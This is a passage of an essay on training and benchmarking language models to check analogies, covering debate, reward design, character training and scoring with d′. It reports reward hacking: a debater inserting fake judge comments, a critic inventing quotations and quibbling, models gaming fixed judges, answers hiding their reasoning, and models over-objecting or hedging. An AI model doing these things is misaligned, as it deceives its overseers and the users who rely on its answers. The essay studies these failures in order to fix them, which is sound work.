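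In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this on competition mathematics, using a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and a weaker judge. They call the answerer Alice and the critic Bob. The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or to Bob. By 60% of the way through training, she did this in almost every answer. With Bob, those tricks didn't appear, and the judge stayed about as accurate as before for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly. The gain at the peak was small, but with Bob, accuracy also stayed near the peak instead of collapsing. That stability matters for analogies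 because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of his prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode it. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, he made up quotations. In early experiments with no length limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers capped them at 150 words or fewer.

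An opponent with these incentives would object to every analogy, even the good ones. That may do little harm if the judge dismisses the bad objections and only Alice answers users. But Bob and Alice share the same weights, so some of his habits could carry over to her. Rewarding Bob only when the judge reaches the true verdict would remove the incentive to quibble, but it requires an answer key. Kenton and colleagues tried this, and Bob learned slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn and inconsistent.

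Other experiments have been less favourable. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar study in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On analogies, the critic and judge might easily share a gap in knowledge. If neither knows how a database binds values, Bob will probably object that the lock is made of metal, and the judge will have no good way to decide.

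Debate also has a deeper weakness, *obfuscated arguments*. A debater may build a long argument that contains a hidden error, and an honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the faulty step. If one step in fifty is wrong, an opponent who has to guess will name it 2% of the time. Otherwise the judge will check a sound step and side with the argument. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns of a related risk, that debaters who become more capable than their judge could be rewarded for sophisticated errors that the judge finds plausible.

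A flaw is much easier to hide in a long policy argument that borrows one point each from nuclear treaties, aviation rules and drug trials than in a single comparison with a lock. One proposed remedy is *prover-estimator debate*, which *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) cites. One side breaks its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent estimates how likely each is to be true without having to identify the one fatal step.

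### A reward that leaves sound analogies alone

Suppose a hypothetical training set contains 100 answers with analogies, 50 sound and 50 broken. The simplest reward gives the model 1 point for each answer where it adds a caveat. A model that always writes "no analogy is perfect" would score 100, while a model that correctly flags only the broken analogies would score 50.

A better reward gives 1 point for naming the critical difference in a broken analogy, gives 1 point for leaving a sound analogy alone, and subtracts 1 point for a false alarm. Any caveat that weakens a sound analogy's conclusion counts as a false alarm. A model that always hedges gets nothing for the broken analogies, since it never names the difference, and loses a point on each of the 50 sound ones.

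But a model that never objects to anything gets 50 points under this reward, all from the sound analogies. Compare it with a mediocre checker that finds 70% of the breaks and raises false alarms on 40% of the sound analogies. The checker earns 35 points on the broken ones. On the sound ones it gains 30 and loses 20, for a total of 45. Training would push it towards silence. Subtracting another point for each missed break fixes this:

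| Model | 1 per caveat | Reward with a fine for false alarms | Fine for missed breaks as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hedges | 100 | −50 | −100 |
| Never objects | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Finds 70% of breaks, 40% false alarms | 55 | 45 | 30 |
| Perfect checker | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Let *h* be the share of breaks that the model finds and *f* the share of sound analogies that it objects to. If only false alarms are penalized, checking scores higher than staying silent when *h* is more than twice *f*. If missed breaks are penalized too, the average score is *h* − *f*, so checking scores higher whenever *h* is greater than *f*.

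The proportion of sound analogies in training also matters. If nine out of ten were sound, then even with both penalties, checking would earn more reward than staying silent only if *h* were more than nine times *f*. An equal mix therefore encourages more objections than users may want, if most of the analogies they meet are sound. It may still be a good way to start, because a model that never objects can't learn which objections are right.

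*ReCrit* (2026) uses a similar reward for scientific questions. A model answers, goes through a round of criticism and answers again. It gets 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and loses 1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one and 0.1 for staying wrong. If half the first answers are right, a model that never changes its answers averages 0.25, and one that corrects every wrong answer and keeps every right one averages 0.8. On yes-or-no questions, a model that gives in to every criticism then averages 0, which is worse than never changing its answers.

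That reward depends only on the answers, so it would not catch a right conclusion reached for a wrong reason, as when the lock argument happens to reach the correct answer about table names. The reward for analogies needs to depend on both the difference the model names and its final conclusion. If the training data includes a description of each planted break, the judge only has to decide whether the model's objection matches it. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found that models were much better at this sort of matching than at judging questions unaided.

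### Ways to earn the reward without checking

If the model writes its own analogies and earns a point for each flaw it catches, its easiest strategy is to plant obvious flaws. For example, it could compare a parameterised query to an umbrella, then point out that databases don't get wet.

The reward weights in *DeepSeekMath-V2* suggest a defence. The model that writes the proofs also assesses them, and the reward is 0.76 times the quality of the proof plus 0.24 times the quality of the assessment. A worthless proof that the model rates as worthless earns 0.24, the same proof rated as perfect earns nothing, and a perfect proof rated accurately earns 1. The model is therefore rewarded for admitting that a proof failed, but it earns about four times as much for getting the proof right. A reward for checking analogies could likewise give the most weight to the final answer to the user. Alternatively,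 people or a separate model could supply the analogies, as contractors supplied the bugs for CriticGPT.

A model could also stop making analogies if every analogy risks a penalty and plain statements don't. Sometimes that would be an improvement, since bound values, for example, can be explained accurately without comparing them to a lock. But beginners would lose explanations that help them, and the model would get no practice at judging users' analogies. Including prompts that already contain an analogy, or that ask for one, would reduce the reward for avoiding analogies.

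The analogy might also disappear from the answer but remain in the reasoning. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues applied their reward only to the visible answer, not to the chain of thought. After training, the answers shared 35% fewer words with the reasoning. Shared wording is a crude measure, but it shows how an answer can diverge from the reasoning behind it. A model might think of a lock, conclude "only partial", and then present the conclusion without the comparison, so the reader can't tell that it came from an analogy.

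The model can also learn what the judge rewards. Alice's fake comments from the judge were crude enough for a person to notice. A subtler version would be a confident, specific objection that sounds important but is irrelevant, such as "Locks fail gradually as their metal wears, whereas software doesn't age." Training against a fixed judge gives the model thousands of attempts to find phrases that work. Using several judges helps less than one might hope, since Zhou's panel of three accepted most of the wrong answers. Having the judge answer the question about the target first looks more promising, as long as the judge can answer it correctly.

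### Describing the habit instead of scoring it

A developer can avoid some of these problems by not using a reward. In *character training*, researchers write a description of how a model should behave and train the model until it acts as though the description were always in its prompt. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* to give a model a moderate dislike of risk. The teacher was a copy of the model with the description in its prompt. Another copy answered the same questions without the description and learned to match the teacher's probabilities.

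Like moderate risk aversion, analogy-checking is easy for a model to overdo. A moderately risk-averse model should take a guaranteed \$40 over an even chance of \$100, but should turn down a guaranteed \$5 for a 75% chance of \$600. Dhoot and colleagues therefore included tests where the riskier choice was right. One of their four models became too cautious on every borderline question, even though the description included an instruction not to be timid.

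They also found that statements about character, such as "I am risk-averse", generally worked better than instructions for particular situations. That might not hold for analogies, but it would be worth comparing the five-step procedure with a description such as "I look for the difference that would break my comparison, and I leave the comparison alone if I can't find one."

This method is limited because the teacher is the same model with a longer prompt. If the prompted model can't tell a critical difference from a harmless one, the student can't learn to do so from it. Character training could make checking a habit, but a reward might then be necessary to make the model good at it.

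### Once a failure has a score

Models may soon do much of the work of designing such training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems that public benchmarks already measured, including deception and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). The agents repeatedly proposed and tested training methods and data. They reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

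Twenty-eight experienced researchers worked on the same benchmarks, and their methods did less well than the agents' methods. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods repeatedly, while each researcher had up to eight hours to design a method without that feedback. Even so, the agents did no better when they started with the researchers' ideas.

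If analogy-checking had a good benchmark, agents could test the rewards, critics and descriptions above far faster than people could. They would also find and exploit any weakness in the benchmark. For example, if it contained only broken analogies, they would arrive at a model that scores very well by objecting to everything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more generally that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor models notice.

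## Building a test of analogy-checking

Nobody appears to have published a benchmark for analogy-checking. The design below is a proposal that has not been run on any model, but researchers have built most of its parts for other purposes.

Some existing material deals with analogies directly. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) scores analogies on a 0-to-3 rubric, and on one prompt a model earns all 3 points only if it also identifies the analogy's key limitations. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) pairs each story with a true analogy and a false one. A test of analogy-checking could show the model only one of the two, so that it has to judge that analogy instead of picking the better one.

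### Items that depend on one fact

Here is a new item about a disease:

> A country has had no measles cases for ten years. But vaccination is like mowing a lawn, which stays short only while somebody keeps cutting it. If the country stops routine vaccination, measles will come back.

This analogy holds because measles still circulates elsewhere and travellers can bring it in. Replacing "measles" with "smallpox" breaks the analogy. Mown grass grows back from its roots, but the vaccination campaign left no infected person for smallpox to spread from, and the virus has no animal host. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and the disease has not returned even though countries stopped routine vaccination.

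A model could do well on this pair by learning that every argument about smallpox is broken. Adding a comparison with the opposite conclusion removes that shortcut:

| Comparison and conclusion | Measles | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Like a lawn that needs mowing, so vaccination must continue | Sound | Broken |
| Like the dodo, which nobody guards against, so vaccination can stop | Broken | Sound |

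Each disease and each comparison now appears in one sound argument and one broken one, so no single word reveals the answer. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) reports that a program looking only at which words appeared scored 0.87 at telling answerable from unanswerable questions in one public set. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program scored only 0.59 on a set where both the sound questions and those with false assumptions came from the same Reddit forum. Anyone building a test of analogy-checking should run a program like this on the items and rewrite them if it does much better than guessing.

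The lock comparison already provides a software pair, escaping and bound values. For mathematics, one item could argue that because the order of multiplication doesn't matter for ordinary numbers, it doesn't matter for polynomials either. That conclusion is true, but the same argument fails for matrices (grids of numbers), where reversing the order usually changes the result. The test should also include broken analogies with true conclusions, such as the lock argument applied to table names, because a model can pass those by luck.

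Contested subjects need a different kind of pair, because no fact settles whether an advanced AI is like a chimpanzee. The two items can instead make the same comparison and draw different conclusions from it. In the sound item, the conclusion is that an AI's good behaviour *might* not last, and in the broken one it is that the behaviour *probably* won't.

Writing good pairs takes a lot of work. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) made 1,800 pairs of database questions, each with one sound question and one flawed one. For most types of flaw, a model inserted a single flaw into a sound question, then a second model reviewed the result, and then people did. Only 2,248 of 15,192 candidates passed both reviews.

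### Four separate scores

For the smallpox version of the lawn argument, the scores would work like this:

- **Detecting the break:** the model says that the comparison fails here.
- **Locating it:** the model explains that grass regrows from its roots, while smallpox has no infected people left to spread from.
- **Correcting the conclusion:** the model says that routine vaccination can stop. "Nobody needs the vaccine" would go too far, because some laboratory staff work with related viruses.
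- **Leaving sound analogies alone:** given the measles version, the model keeps the conclusion at full strength.

A single score would hide large differences between these abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested older models on their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors but corrected only 27% when asked to verify its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%, perhaps because a model that solves a problem again sometimes gets the right answer without noticing its mistake. Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so GPT-3.5's 82% could partly reflect a tendency to call answers wrong.

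A model can also find the right place without knowing whether anything is wrong there. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, had 15 open models look for errors in medical notes. Each faulty note had a correct version that differed by one sentence, for example by naming a different bacterium, and the models saw the two notes separately. Models often called both notes faulty. In about 70% of these failures on the largest English set, the model had quoted the faulty sentence. In 38% of them, it quoted the relevant sentence in both notes and called both versions wrong. A model that mentions roots should therefore get credit for locating the break in the lawn argument only if it explains why they matter.

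In another setting, detection was the main difficulty. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, gave 11 models flawed requests for recommendations, such as a request for a book with type larger than 12 points when the catalogue didn't list type sizes. The models noticed 52% of the flaws on average. When they did notice a flaw, they scored 0.84 out of 1 for identifying it and 0.79 for responding sensibly. Anyone who checks the catalogue can see that an entry is missing, but recognising a wrong diagnosis takes medical knowledge. Analogies probably include both kinds of problem.

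Models may also notice a problem and not mention it. *MMPCBench* (2026), a test with images, reports that reasoning models often identify an error in their reasoning and leave it out of the answer. The main score should therefore depend on the answer the user sees. The reasoning, when available, can help explain a failure.

### Scoring 100 broken and 100 sound analogies

Suppose two models take a test made of 100 matched pairs. Model A flags 90 of the broken analogies and 60 of the sound ones, while model B flags 70 and 10. Model A would win on a test with only broken analogies, but the sound ones reverse the result:

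| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Broken analogies flagged (hits) | 90 | 70 |
| Sound analogies flagged (false alarms) | 60 | 10 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity index *d′* | 1.03 | 1.81 |
| Pairs with both answers right | 30 to 40 | 60 to 70 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of broken analogies that a model flags and the share of sound ones that it leaves alone. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate:

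balanced accuracy = (*H* + 1 − *F*) / 2

For A this is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65, and for B it is (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.80. A model that flags everything or nothing gets 0.5.

The *sensitivity index*, written *d′* and pronounced "d prime", comes from signal detection theory. Imagine that every analogy arouses some amount of suspicion in the model, and that the model objects whenever its suspicion passes a threshold. The suspicion levels for sound analogies form one bell curve, and those for broken analogies form another of the same width, further along the scale. The index measures the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

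*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. The value of *d′* is 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03 for A and 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.81 for B.

The same theory gives the threshold, or *criterion*, as *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2. A negative *c* means that the model says yes readily. Here *c* is −0.77 for A and +0.38 for B, so A objects much more freely. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models can tell a photograph's true location from a nearby decoy, uses *d′* and *c* to separate that ability from readiness to say yes. If the bell curves are a fair description, a model's balanced accuracy can rise or fall when only its threshold changes, while *d′* stays the same.

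The index has no finite value when a hit rate or false-alarm rate is 0 or 1, because *z*(0) and *z*(1) are infinite. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a standard correction, which adds half an item to each count and one to each total, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101. The models in that study caught nearly every target, so their *d′* values differed only because of false alarms. A test of analogies needs some breaks that even the best models miss.

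Counting the pairs a model gets completely right is simpler and doesn't involve bell curves. Model A left 40 sound analogies alone, so it got at most 40 pairs completely right. It missed 10 broken analogies, which could spoil at most 10 of those pairs, so it got at least 30. By the same reasoning, model B got between 60 and 70.

Guessing would get 25% of pairs right, but 13 of the 15 models that Zhang and Beheshti tested averaged less than that. Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, flagged 94% of the faulty notes and 93% of the correct ones, so it got both notes right in only about 5% of pairs. On the largest English set, the three models with the best F1 scores had the three worst pair scores. These were small or medium-sized open models. GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tested only on that set, got 42% of pairs right.

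Developers should also report results for a realistic mix of sound and broken analogies, because the measures above don't show how often a model's objections would be right in ordinary use. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 analogies that users meet are broken. At the rates above, A would raise 615 objections, of which 45 would be right, and B would raise 130, of which 35 would be right. Even B, the better model, would be wrong in almost three-quarters of its objections.

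### Checking when nobody asks

Users rarely ask a model to check an analogy, so the main version of the test shouldn't mention checking. It could contain the smallpox argument and a request for help drafting a vaccination budget. Other versions could add a warning that the argument may be flawed, or a statement that it is.

Lin and colleagues did this with their database questions. In one example, a user asks about "the person with id 5", but the database has no table of people, and a model silently assumes that the user means an actor. When prompted only for SQL, 16 models recognised 32% of the flaws on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 49%.

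Warnings produced far more objections to both kinds of question:

| Prompt | Flawed questions called invalid | Sound questions called invalid | Balanced accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question may contain errors | 70% | 17% | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| The question does contain a flaw | 96% | 68% | 0.64 | 1.31 |

The last two columns are calculated from the pooled counts for all 16 models. The stronger prompt lowered the models' threshold for calling a question flawed but did not make them better at telling flawed questions from sound ones.

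Wagner found the same with real questions from Reddit. Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false assumption when it was only asked to answer. When told to point out any false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions, for instance by wrongly stating that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false assumptions and 78% of the sound questions, so its challenges didn't distinguish between the two at all. Both are small models, and larger ones may do better.

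Without prompting, models can have a strong bias against objecting. In a check on 400 pairs, the models that Chen and colleagues tested noticed 49% of the flawed requests and objected to only 0.55% of the sound ones. Comparing prompted and unprompted results would help developers decide what to train. A model with a high *d′* when warned, but few hits otherwise, needs to learn to check without being reminded. If *d′* is low under every prompt, the model needs better judgement, which reminders won't provide.

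### Testing a model on its own analogies

Since planted errors can differ from natural ones, the test also needs analogies that the model wrote itself. It could collect and use them in four steps:

1. Ask the model 200 questions that invite a comparison, such as how much protection parameterised queries give, without mentioning checking.
2. Have experts, who don't know which model wrote the answers, mark any critical difference that an answer overlooks and write down the conclusion that the facts support.
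3. Give each text back to the model for review under several labels.
4. Compare its hits and false alarms under each label.

The first answers alone show how often the model gives users a conclusion that rests on a broken analogy. The test should also record how many analogies the model makes, because it could reach fewer such conclusions just by avoiding analogies.

For the third step, the same text should appear in four versions: as the model's own earlier reply, and in a user's message labelled as the model's work, labelled as somebody else's, or unlabelled. The experiment that moved "The answer is 3" from the user's message to the model's reply changed both the speaker and the position of the error, so Tsui draws conclusions about a text's role in the conversation and not about who wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) changed the label and found that models rated the same output more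 favourably when it was attributed to them than when it was attributed to another model. Using all four versions would show whether position or supposed authorship matters more for analogies.

The sound analogies are essential here too. Suppose a model catches 40% of the breaks in its own work and wrongly flags 10% of the sound analogies. When the same texts carry a colleague's name, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 25%. The model catches more breaks only because it is more critical of a colleague's work. Its ability to tell broken analogies from sound ones, measured by *d′*, has fallen slightly, from 1.03 to 0.93.

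This part of the test needs many texts. If experts found breaks in 40 of the 200 answers, the margin of error on a detection rate near 50% would be about 15 percentage points. Developers would also have to repeat the comparison after training. Tsui reports that fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced its blind spot by 76%.

### How much of the scoring can a judge model do?

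Experts can't read every answer from every model, but judge models have a mixed record with analogies. *ANVIL* (Noviello, Birillo and Migut, 2026) presents a system that explains computing concepts through analogies and animations. Eleven computing teachers rated its analogies for nine concepts, mostly favourably. To test whether GPT-5.2 could also recognise bad analogies, the researchers generated three deliberately faulty ones.

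Agreement between the judge and the experts on the soundness of the mapping, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.67 on a four-point scale and 0.81 when the ratings were reduced to good or bad. But the comparison seems to have covered only 12 analogies, and a single disagreement could produce the 0.81. Three faulty examples are also too few to show which kinds of break the judge misses.

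The rating scales may miss places where an analogy breaks down. One animation compared a *stack*, a data structure in which a program can reach only the top item, to a pile of pancakes. In later discussions, teachers objected that showing the whole pile obscured this restriction. The scales measured how much of the concept the analogy covered and how consistent the mapping was, but not where the analogy would mislead a student.

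Barakat and Kochmar (2026), in *Teaching Through Analogies*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge on a larger set. Their system makes a teaching analogy by finding a source, matching its parts to the target's, writing an explanation and evaluating the result. Seven graduate students and the judge each rated 45 pairings, with three possible sources for each of 15 concepts. The judge's average correlation with the students was 0.51 for how well an analogy explained the concept, but only 0.34 for the soundness of its mapping, which matters most for analogy-checking. The students also agreed with each other least about soundness. The judge did better at ranking the three sources for a concept, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.71 for five of the seven students.

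Judges are much more reliable when they have less to decide. Lin and colleagues asked judges whether a response recognised a flaw and whether it named the intended type. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human annotators was 0.95 on the first question and 0.91 on the second, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 reached 0.94 and 0.82. These results support giving the judge a written description of each break to match responses against, as in the reward for analogies. For the model's own analogies, the experts' notes can serve as that description.

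High agreement between two judges can be misleading when failures are rare. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, two judges agreed 89.6% of the time about whether a model had failed to defend its moral argument. But only about 18% of the defences failed, so judges marking failures at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement is around 0.65. Both judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the models under test. The analogy test should therefore use judges from different developers, let no judge score models from its own family, and have people settle disagreements.

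### Leaked items and divided experts

Once a test is public, its items can end up in training data, and a model may then have memorised that the smallpox argument is broken. Even new items may resemble analogies that people have discussed online. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out memorisation because they built their test from public datasets.

Researchers who study letter strings avoid this by scrambling the alphabet, and a test of analogies could similarly use invented targets. One item might describe a fictional cattle disease in a page of background facts, including that wild deer still carry it. In the matched item, the last infected animal died decades ago and no other species can catch the disease. The deciding fact has to appear among less important ones, or the prompt will give away the answer. Test builders could invent new diseases for every release and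 keep both items in each pair private, since knowing one answer reveals the other.

Invented items also help separate a model's ability to check analogies from its knowledge of the subject. If a model does well on the fictional diseases but badly on real ones, it probably lacks facts about the real ones. If it does well only on real ones, it may be relying on memory.

Disagreement among experts is harder to fix. After long discussion, the LMCA experts still disagreed about the critique that compared poverty to losing one's legs. For contested analogies, several experts should mark the critical differences independently before discussing them, and the test should record any disagreement that remains. If seven out of ten experts think the chimpanzee comparison fails to support "probably", a model that calls it broken shouldn't get the same credit as one that spots the mistake about smallpox.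 It would be fairer to score the model on how well it predicts the spread of expert opinion, report that score separately from *d′*, and compare it with how well each expert predicts the others.
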